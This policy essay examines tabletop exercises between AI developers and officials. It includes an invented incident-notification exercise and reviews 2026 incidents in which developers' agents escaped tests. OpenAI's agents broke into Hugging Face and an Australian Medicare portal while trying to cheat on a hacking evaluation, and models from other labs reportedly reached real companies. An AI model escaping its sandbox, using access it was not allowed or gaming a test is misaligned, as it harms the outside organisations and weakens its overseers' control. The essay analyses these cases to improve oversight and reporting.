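For an exercise between developers and officials, a scenario set nearer to the present is usually better. The two groups already disagree about how fast AI will improve, and a distant scenario can lead them to spend the session arguing about that. If half the discussion is about whether a model could really do what the briefing says, the organisers have either set the scenario too far ahead or explained the technology badly.

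Real events can overtake a scenario set in the near future. In October 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentioned that OpenAI's models had escaped their testing environments. If the story is too close to a real incident, an employee may also defend what the company did, or a lawyer may forbid attendance during an investigation. Designers can reduce this problem without moving the date by changing the victim, the type of system and the order of events.

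### One long run or many short ones

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three sizes of game. Simple decision games take one to two hours. Tabletop exercises take longer to prepare and play, and full-scale wargames can last more than a week and may need a year or more of planning. Longer games generally give more detailed information, but the total time required of players rises quickly. An eight-hour game with 16 players takes 128 person-hours, the same as four two-hour games with 16 different players each.

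Short runs are better for finding out whether a result depends on the group, and more senior people can attend them. But a group short of time can put off a decision by agreeing to set up a working group. If every short run ends that way, the organisers should allow more time or ask for a harder decision.

A long exercise lets players face the consequences of a bad choice. It also gives them time to get tired, answer emails or send a deputy, so the players who later break an agreement may not have made it.

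Organisers can also bring the same people together repeatedly. This would be less useful for measuring how different people react but probably better for building working relationships. By January 2025, the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had held 11 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and national security, with what Brookings (2025) calls consistent teams of experts. Developers and officials could follow this model, meeting twice a year and playing a new incident each time.

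### Attribution, secrecy and commercial information

Players usually speak more freely if nobody will quote them. A journalist covering a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution for *How AI could make wars go nuclear* agreed not to name or directly quote any participant. CISA named the companies that attended its first exercise but did not publish what they had said.

Confidentiality rules cannot guarantee secrecy. A former US official who took part in unofficial talks with China told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that someone at every meeting was probably assigned to collect information on the Americans. Ordinary exercises may be less exposed, but a developer's staff should still not bring information that would do serious damage if a competitor learned it.

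When competitors attend, a developer that answers realistically about security might reveal where it is weak, and one that discusses an unreleased model might reveal how far ahead it is. The simplest solution is to invent both the company and its test results. Organisers can also invite one developer at a time, though they then can't see how competitors would treat each other. Officials need the same protection for classified information, and an invented intelligence report can provide it.

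If confidentiality rules are too loose, companies may send a lawyer who says little, but if they are too strict, outsiders cannot tell who played the developer, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise. A reasonable minimum is to publish how many players came from developers and government, and which roles each group filled. Because a typical run has so few players, organizers may need to combine figures from several runs so that nobody can identify an individual.

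### Who writes the report

The organisers usually write the report because they know the exercise best, but they may have designed the exercise to explore a danger they already believed in. For about a quarter of Intelligence Rising's runs, the facilitator also prepared a report for the client. This gives the players' organisation something to use but can make it awkward to criticise that organisation.

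A government host can make it more likely that someone acts on the findings. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and asks readers for improvements, which is sensible after a single day's work, but it also recommends that governments act immediately.

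Participants can also write a joint report. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) sets out recommendations from American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy. A similar report by developers and officials would be harder for either side to dismiss, but it might leave out everything important they disagreed about, so it should include a separate statement from each side on what remained in dispute.

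When an exercise is meant to produce a plan, it is better to test a draft before release because the players' objections can still change the text. In June 2024, Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reported that CISA would test its playbook after releasing it, but CISA tested a draft first.

A report that attributes its findings only to "participants" probably leaves out useful information. Developers may have opposed a proposal that every official supported, and readers need to know that to judge whether it would work. It is also suspicious if the organisers could have written all the recommendations before anyone played. Letting players check a draft for accuracy would help, provided neither developers nor officials could veto the conclusions.

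### Missing players and exercises with China

Developers also run exercises without officials. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning is mainly about how to educate members of Congress, but the article doesn't mention any members of Congress or other officials taking part. The companies may therefore be imagining how politicians would respond, much as RAND's players responded to an imagined company.

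The most important missing participants are Chinese officials and companies. Robot Insurgency's players wanted Beijing's help, and Intelligence Rising usually has teams for China and a Chinese company, but there is no sign that Chinese officials or staff from Chinese developers have played in either. Of Intelligence Rising's 43 runs, 35 took place in Europe, the United States or Singapore, and the other eight were online. In the Hoover wargame, which involved an AI-enabled defence system and a crisis over Taiwan, Washington staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese generals.

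Specialists who know Chinese policy well can still miss how a decision would move through the Chinese system. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on many years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, lists reluctance to pass bad news upwards and fragmented intelligence among China's weaknesses in a crisis. It also warns that American leaders may misread a slow reply. These simulations were not about AI, but the problems would matter if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Beijing might not reply for a day because nobody had told its leaders, and Washington might take the silence as an admission of guilt.

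At least one documented AI exercise included Chinese participants. It was part of a series of "Track 2" talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials. A former US official described to DefenseScoop a tabletop role play between two countries with names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, a weapon from one country hits a plane and kills a pilot from the other. The first country says that it didn't intend the attack and that an algorithm went wrong.

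The players quickly recognised that, with tensions so high, neither side would believe such a claim. To be believed, a country would need to have done extensive work on safety standards and transparency before the accident. The former official called this a "big eye-opener for the Chinese", who he or she said had preferred to discuss general principles. The group then worked on guidelines for testing military AI, including how to investigate an accident when neither country would let the other lead.

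This is one anonymous American's account of what the Chinese side learned. The underlying concern has some support in China. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection, that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. But their warning doesn't show that the exercise changed anyone's mind.

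The series also shows that this work can be slow. The participants spent a long time on definitions and understood their differences only after writing them down. This was partly because the Americans' word "system" could become "platform" when translated into Chinese and back. An exercise in two languages would need a short glossary and more time per turn.

Chinese experts have also taken part in talks that were not exercises. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues, and had produced reports on AI terminology. Three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, travelled to China in spring 2026 to discuss the loss of control of AI, a trip they recount in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). The digital-economy dialogue that produced the *Consensus Agreement* included people from industry, so it is possible to get companies to attend such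 a meeting.

DefenseScoop mentions no Chinese AI company in the Green-Land exercise, which had a military scenario. Other exercises with Chinese players may have taken place in private, but there is no public account of one in which a Chinese developer's staff decided what their company would do. The fictional country names could also make it easier for such staff to take part, because an employee from Beijing could explain when "Green-Land's" leading company would inform its government without appearing to speak for a real company.

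### An invented exercise for 16 players

The following exercise and all its results are invented. The exercise is about how soon a developer should tell the government that its AI agents have got into another company's computers.

Seven employees of AI developers play the developer's chief executive, head of security, head of safety, lawyer, press officer, government-affairs manager and the engineer who runs the agents. Seven serving officials represent the National Security Council staff, the cybersecurity agency, the FBI, the Justice Department, an intelligence agency, a body that tests AI models and the White House press office. As far as possible, they all play roles close to their real jobs. Two people from an ordinary business play the chief executive and the head of computer security at the outside company, which schedules freight for several ports. A facilitator, two referees and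 a notetaker run the exercise, in addition to the 16 players.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Roles, confidentiality and rules |
| 15–25 | Each player fills in the first form, in silence |
| 25–70 | Turn 1 |
| 70–115 | Turn 2 |
| 115–130 | Break |
| 130–175 | Turn 3 |
| 175–190 | Each team reveals what it knew and did |
| 190–230 | Debriefing |
| 230–240 | Each player fills in the second form, in silence |

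Each turn has five minutes for reading, 20 for discussion in separate rooms, 15 for calls and meetings between teams, and five for writing down decisions. The developer starts with a log showing that about 40 agents have left an internal test and entered the freight company's system. The freight company knows only that its computers are slow, and the officials know nothing.

Each turn begins with an inject:

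1. **Developer only:** The agents have been inside for nine hours and have copied staff passwords. Stopping them immediately would erase the memory that shows how they escaped.
2. **Officials only:** Two ports report failures in the freight company's software, and an intelligence analyst suspects a foreign state.
3. **Everyone:** A journalist has a screenshot that identifies the developer and will publish in one hour.

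If the developer has called the government by turn 2, the officials can correct the analyst. Otherwise, they may start preparing a response against the wrong country. An early call also needs a possible downside, because the answers will be biased downward if only silence leads to bad outcomes. The referees therefore have a prewritten rule that an early call may lead the FBI to demand that the company preserve its servers, which would slow the engineers trying to contain the agents.

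The form describes the event in general terms: a developer discovers that its agents are inside another company's system without permission, they are still running, and nobody has found any damage. It then asks:

- Within how many hours of the discovery should the developer first tell the government? Give one number. A phone call to the cybersecurity agency's duty desk is enough.
- What do you think the median answer from the other group will be?
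- Which additional fact would change your answer most?

The starting point and the meaning of "tell" have to be exact. Otherwise an official may be thinking of a phone call and a lawyer of a full written report, and much of the gap between their answers will come from the wording. The form gives the officials a hint about the story, so the facilitator has to remind them to act only on what they would know in their roles. Players mark their group and use a code instead of their names, which lets the organisers match each person's two forms.

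Suppose the two groups give these answers to the first question:

| Group and time | Answers in hours, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before | 12, 24, 24, 48, 72, 72, 96 | 48 |
| Government, before | 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 | 4 |
| Developer, after | 4, 6, 12, 12, 24, 24, 72 | 12 |
| Government, after | 2, 2, 4, 6, 6, 12, 24 | 6 |

The median of seven answers is the fourth when they are ranked. The gap between the developer's median and the government's was 48 − 4 = 44 hours before the exercise and 12 − 6 = 6 hours afterwards, so it shrank by 38 hours. The developer's median fell by 36 hours and the government's rose by two. The calculation leaves out the freight company's two players, who also fill in the form.

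The smaller gap would show that the two groups' typical answers to this question were closer at the end of the afternoon than at the beginning. It would also be reasonable evidence that they had found some common ground, especially if answers to the third question showed both groups worrying about the same facts. But people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, or learned something from the debriefing that a lecture could have taught them. Giving the same forms to another 16 people before and after a seminar on the same incident would help distinguish between these explanations.

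The groups are also very small. If the two developer players who wrote 12 on the second form had written 24, the developer's median would be 24 and the gap would triple to 18 hours. One developer player still wrote 72, the number of hours in the planned federal reporting rule. If that player was the lawyer, and the company wouldn't call without the lawyer's approval, then 72 was the answer that mattered most, and the median doesn't show it.

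A smaller gap also wouldn't mean that the new answers were right. If both medians had ended at 48 hours, the gap would be zero, but the agents could still spend two days in the freight company's computers before anyone told the government. Sometimes a gap should remain, because the company has to contain the agents while officials have to consider whether other companies are in danger.

The second question measures how well each group understands the other. If the officials' median guess for the developer is 200 hours before the exercise, they are off by 152 hours, since the developer's median is 48. If their guess afterwards is close to 12, they understand developers' views much better, even if they still want the call sooner.

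The form can't show whether a real company would call the duty desk. Three months later, the organisers could ask the players the same questions again and ask the developers whether they had added a deadline and the duty desk's number to their incident plans.

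## What officials and developers assume about each other, and what happened in 2026

On the form in the invented exercise, officials and developers guess each other's answers. Players in real exercises make such guesses constantly but rarely write them down. In 2026, developers' own AI agents broke into outside organisations, so some of these guesses can be compared with what happened.

### What officials expect of developers

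RAND's players knew the government could not yet examine a frontier model properly, so they repeatedly asked for people who could. They seem to have assumed that such a team would get access to the right model and report back in time to be useful. The scripts encouraged this assumption, since the one for Robot Insurgency identified the culprit for the players.

American exercises also point players towards a foreign state. Robot Insurgency opens with military options already under consideration, and even the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise about a lab accident came to include signs of foreign interference. Security officials are probably already inclined to think this way, since hostile governments are a large part of their job.

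Officials also expect to have a company they can pressure. The European cabinets had one until the open-weight model appeared. Even the players in RAND's economic games, who feared the AI companies' power, pictured a firm whose managers could agree or refuse.

### What developers expect of officials

The fullest account of the companies' side is an Axios report of 9 October 2026, republished by Ya Libnan, which says executives are privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt. The disaster they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. It could begin if a swarm of agents escaped from a company's internal tests, or if somebody found a harmful use for a model already available. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others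 had already warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

A month before the midterm elections, the planners assumed that Democrats would come out stronger and move fast to shut AI down after a disaster. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because members of Congress might not understand the technology, the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure, and nobody could recall the open-weight models already in circulation. The executives thought regulation had no chance of passing for the time being. They hoped to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a catastrophe by educating members of Congress beforehand.

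OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of scenarios that are "not treated as inevitable". Most of the rest of the Axios report comes from unnamed sources and leaves out who played, how long a session lasted and what anyone changed afterwards. It is decent evidence of what worries some executives, but it reveals little about the exercises. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) also points out that the companies have a commercial interest, because after a disaster they might have to argue that their products are indispensable for containing the danger while others demand that they stop selling them.

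Rehearsing a political revolt is also different from drilling the engineers who would have to stop the agents, for which OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

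OpenAI's list of improvements to incident response does not include drills, though the 30-minute rule would be easy to rehearse. Someone could send the duty engineer a fake alert at three in the morning and see whether she is willing to stop an expensive training run. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

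### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that got stuck on the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
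| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team, but not the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded an internal server; OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder it could not identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public and law enforcement |
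| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI named its models as the source | The public |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that it did not know which model had powered the attack or whether a company was hosting that model. Nobody knew until four days later, when OpenAI's own investigation and a conversation with Hugging Face revealed that OpenAI itself was the attacker. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which cites OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and made the discovery when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

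Press reports describe only a small government role in the incident, though officials may have done more in private. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported on 23 July that the FBI had declined to comment. On the same day, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Hugging Face had already complained to the police about an unknown attacker, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint now that the attacker had turned out to be OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

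The outage in early July also tests one participant's view in CISA's first exercise that ordinary security processes could handle AI incidents. OpenAI's security team took the ordinary steps of closing a known hole, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the server. On 8 July, the day of the rebuild, the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. Ordinary intruders also come back, but here OpenAI had restarted the agents itself by resuming its tests. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI later said that it had first seen the incident mainly as a security problem, and only afterwards as one of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

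Hugging Face also had a problem that none of the published exercise accounts anticipates. It wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. In the FlowGPT exercises, the criminals had used the open-weight model. If cybersecurity specialists are right that stopping rogue AI takes more AI, defenders will need access to that AI before an attack. OpenAI (2026) says it has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider use of its models.

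### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody had noticed. It was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI and the Australian government say they found no evidence that it saw patients' records.

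Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how the Australian government learned of the break-in, based on emails and messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. Most accounts date the break-in to 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days later.

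| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, then Services Australia and, from 15 September, the Australian Signals Directorate |

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds that the email had five paragraphs and was signed "Best", and that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month while acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

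OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The mistake is understandable, since a lawyer or engineer would rather send one correct report than three that need correcting. But in the invented exercise, the developer's most hesitant player wanted 96 hours, and OpenAI took about 700. A 72-hour limit like the one in the planned US reporting rule would have brought the email forward to mid-August. No reporting deadline could have shortened the first 55 days, which depended on how closely OpenAI watched its agents.

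Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. His own officials were quicker, but nine days is still a long time for a warning to get from an inbox to the top of government. Services Australia spent part of that time checking that the weakness was real, as an agency should, but it could have told the Prime Minister's office in the meantime.

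### Tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Tests by developers other than OpenAI had also reached real organisations. By 2 August, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). bzh.life's Ukrainian-language article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reported that in May, Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

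Freedom Bunker adds Meta to the list and blames a single contractor for the incidents. In this account, the Israeli firm Irregular ran tests for all four developers in environments connected to the live internet, while the models were told they were in a simulation. Irregular warned the four companies in late July, and they then disclosed the incidents one by one over seven weeks.

This account needs some caution because it includes the Hugging Face attack among the contractor's tests, whereas OpenAI says the attack came from an internal evaluation without direct internet access. If the account is right about the other incidents, officials who read the disclosures as they appeared would have seen models from several companies escaping within weeks of one another, and could easily have missed that one firm's mistake was part of the cause. The contractor could see the pattern before any government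 could. Published accounts of the exercises don't mention a testing contractor, and the scenarios usually have one company in trouble at a time.

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about unwanted activity by its models. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that these organisations included the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI generally withholds the names to protect the organisations, so outsiders can't check how soon each one was told.

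### How the assumptions held up

| Assumption | The record in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials can check a developer's claims in time | Doubtful: OpenAI's own records identified the source in July, and Australia waited 84 days for any claim to check |
| A state is behind a serious attack | Wrong for Hugging Face and Medicare |
| There is a company to press | Right, once somebody knew which one |
| A disaster will set off a political revolt | Untested, since no incident did damage on that scale |
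| Politicians mainly need educating | Weak in Australia, where ministers mainly objected to late notice |

Assuming that a state was behind the July intrusion could have done serious harm if the damage had been worse. Hugging Face lost some internal data and credentials, which gave nobody a reason to start a war. If the same agents had shut down a power grid, the government might have spent the nine days between the first intrusion and OpenAI's discovery deciding which country to blame. The corresponding gap in Robot Insurgency is a week.

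Attribution can also mislead when a person is behind the attack. The Axios report republished by Ya Libnan describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Axios presents the case as an example of the damage one person can do, but an official could easily take a Chinese hacker using Chinese models for a Chinese state operation. It is also unclear which developer the South Korean government should press.

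*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how the US government forced Anthropic on 12 June to take down its model Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along without a shared set of facts. Officials could stop the model before they and the company had agreed on how dangerous it was, whereas the cabinets in the FlowGPT exercises hesitated to act against a company they had funded.

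The developers' assumptions about politicians fit Australia poorly. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described the incident's impact as "relatively minor", so ministers seem to have understood it well enough and were angry anyway. A briefing on how models work would not have helped much, but a phone call in August might have. The executives also plan for laws that follow a catastrophe, whereas in Australia a small incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Washington may differ. One Democratic aide told Axios that Congress had set aside its divisions during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis.

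### What the exercises got right and what they missed

Robot Insurgency was right that people might see the effects of an AI attack well before they knew its source. RAND's players were also right to want the developers' help, since OpenAI had the records that explained the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise came closest to the actual cause by imagining a suspected loss of control inside a frontier lab. Its players learned about this from intelligence reports, whereas in July OpenAI discovered its own role and announced it the next day.

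The Medicare email makes CISA's exercises look more useful. Their most modest benefit was that officials and companies learned whom to call, and OpenAI evidently didn't know, or didn't use, a better address in Canberra than a public inbox. OpenAI and officials from other countries took part in the first exercise, but the people who wrote to Services Australia two years later may never have heard of it. The email is therefore weak evidence about the exercise's quality, though it suggests that a contact made by one security chief in Virginia will not reach every team that may need one.

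The documented exercises did not anticipate that a developer's own safety testing could be the source of an incident. The threat came from an intruder in CISA's scenario and from criminals in the FlowGPT exercises, while Robot Insurgency did not specify where its agents came from. The AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise could deceive its developer, but it did so to survive or gain power. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and most of them already had an answer that the company's grading system would have accepted.

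Officials usually ask developers to do more testing, and a test of hacking ability requires the company to relax some safeguards. When such a test goes wrong, the company is the cause of the incident, the main witness and the best source of help. Hugging Face responded much as CISA's 2025 playbook recommends for victims, and warned others within days. The playbook contains less guidance for a developer that discovers it is the attacker.

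The precautions that might have worked in July were the developer's own, which are missing from Robot Insurgency's wish list. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is a little flattering, because the company improved the system knowing what the agents had done. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs, and the company needed no new technology to use the late-May observation, only a way to get it to the right managers. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the safety team's player has to decide whether to bypass the leadership, but the real warning seems to have been lost before it reached that level.

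The exercises also start too late, after somebody has noticed the problem. In the Medicare case, nobody noticed it for 55 days, so nobody could have been briefed about it during that time.

### Why a match is no proof of foresight

Robot Insurgency, like the events of July 2026, involved uncontrolled agents attacking computer systems, but it also had 26 deaths, attacks around the world and agents taking over factories. The overlap is weak evidence that it predicted those events, because most scenarios can look accurate if people count the similarities afterwards and ignore the differences.

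So many scenarios have been written, more than ten by RAND alone, that some are likely to match real events in any case. If ten unrelated scenarios each have a 10% chance of resembling a real event within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Exercise designers also read the same research as everyone else. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. A match between an exercise and a later event may therefore show only that the designers shared a common expectation, which they could have written down without running the exercise.

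A fairer check would compare events with detailed predictions written down beforehand. Organisers could record who they expect to notice an incident first, whom that person will tell, how long it will take and which fact will be in dispute. The documented scenarios would have been rather inaccurate on these points in 2026. They are still useful, since RAND never offered Robot Insurgency as a forecast, and players who had practised acting without a known culprit would have been somewhat better prepared for the week of 13 July.

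### New channels between developers and government

The main American arrangement predates the July incidents. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It provides for the clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities that the Treasury now runs as Gold Eagle, and for a classified process that measures how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on these models to create a licensing requirement. By 9 September the White House had built the voluntary framework, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an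 AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

This should help officials check a developer's claims about a new product, but it would probably not have helped in July. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the 30 days before release would never have begun. To cover that danger, a framework would have to apply from the time a company first lets a capable model use tools internally.

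The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It is unclear how this applies to a developer whose agents broke into computers without being instructed to. Until lawyers know, they may well advise the company to stay silent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges who meets it, and that developers cannot see the classified tests. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing, at a first-year cost of roughly $30 million to $75 million,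 and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. CISA's JCDC, which ran the 2024 exercises, never published clear membership criteria, and CISA's own advisers told it to be more open about them.

Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer, would address the internal models that the order leaves out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in September, and the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the idea and that Altman had pledged to match it. Their usefulness will depend on what they are allowed to see and report. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May could have raised the alarm about the message board only if she had been able to see research models as well as products. To warn the government, she would also have needed a contact there and the right to call without the company's permission. METR and Redwood Research,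 the outside groups that examined the agents' behaviour, came in after the attack.

Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where government and companies would share classified information about threats. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous findings about their models and signs of foreign misuse. In return, they would get intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do. The centre would start with biological risks, and a core staff with security clearances would work in secure facilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology have made related proposals, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days to build such partnerships.

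Her article appeared on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, and she mostly assumes that the threat is a malicious person using a company's model. Her list of things to report does not include a developer's own runaway agents, although "model capability findings" might cover some of what OpenAI saw in May. She wants firewalls that keep shared information away from regulators and police, so that companies will speak openly. This is sensible when a company reports a suspicious customer, but if it reports that its own agents have broken into another firm, the firewall could keep evidence from the police handling the victim's complaint. The centre could instead pass on the warning at once and leave the evidence to the ordinary legal process.

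Hersman recommends a series of tabletop exercises with government and frontier labs to test the centre while its founders are still designing it. The Medicare case would make a good first scenario. The developer's players would find an entry in their logs on 12 August and have to decide whether to report it while the investigation was unfinished and there was no sign that the agent had seen a patient's record.

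## How far the result of a game can be trusted

RAND supports its use of AGI exercises with a claim from "What Can You Learn from a Game?", a 1996 book chapter by the environmental policy researcher Edward Parson. The claim is that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors in a policy problem matter or how they affect one another. According to *Parson* (2007), a blog post that summarises and quotes the chapter, Parson was more sceptical about other uses. He found games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can seldom repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem, since the designers would first have to know something true, important and lasting that the players did not. He saw the most value in games that prompt new ideas.

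By this standard, RAND's search for issues officials have overlooked is a good use of a game. Intelligence Rising's main aim, teaching, is harder to justify.

### What one run can show

A single run of a game can show that something is possible. *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) describes a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. One military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as people had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, an acceptable substitute. Anyone could check the fuel stocks afterwards, so it didn't matter that the invasion was fictional.

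The warning about telephones in Robot Insurgency is similar. An engineer can find out whether the government's emergency communications depend on the networks that an attacker would probably enter first, without believing anything else in the scenario. Other claims depend much more on the game:

| Claim | Support a game can give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A plan has a hole | Strong, if someone can check it afterwards | Officials would coordinate over networks that the agents had probably compromised |
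| Informed people disagree | Strong | Two Moonshots' players split over whether AGI gives a first-mover advantage |
| A question is open | Fair, since an expert outside the room may know the answer | Players didn't know which machines the government could switch off |
| Most officials would choose a certain response | Weak | Every Robot Insurgency group wanted to counterattack |
| An event is likely | None | China invaded Taiwan in about a third of Intelligence Rising's most recent runs |

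The number of invasions in runs of Intelligence Rising depends on the game's rules, its facilitators and how its mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government would act, so running the game more times would not turn that number into an estimate of the real risk of invasion.

Games are also a poor guide to how aggressive real leaders would be. At RAND in the 1950s, Davison saw people who had written boldly become cautious once they had to make decisions in a game. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in War on the Rocks that games give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. Both observations may be right about different games, so a real cabinet might not behave like either group of players.

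*Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes an argument about these limits at RAND in 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on the subject. Levine feared that the scenario people played would seem more real to them than the ones they had not played, and that they would therefore start to think it probable. He also warned that readers would probably treat a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording let them.

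Schelling replied that a game can produce misunderstandings, bluffs and bargaining that no single analyst could invent, but only if it has at least two separate teams, neither of which knows the other's plans. This is a good defence of Intelligence Rising, but it doesn't cover RAND's AGI exercises, in which one committee hears one briefing. Another of his arguments does apply to them. He compared judging how obvious something is to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The artist can't tell how hard the face is to find without showing the picture to someone else. Similarly, RAND's writers know that rogue agents carried out the attack, so they need other people to show them how soon an official would suspect it.

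### Changing one thing at a time

Political scientists have tried to make games work as experiments despite Parson's doubts. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) points out that wargames let researchers study rare events, but that scholars have little guidance on how to use them. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) says that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted advances in social science.

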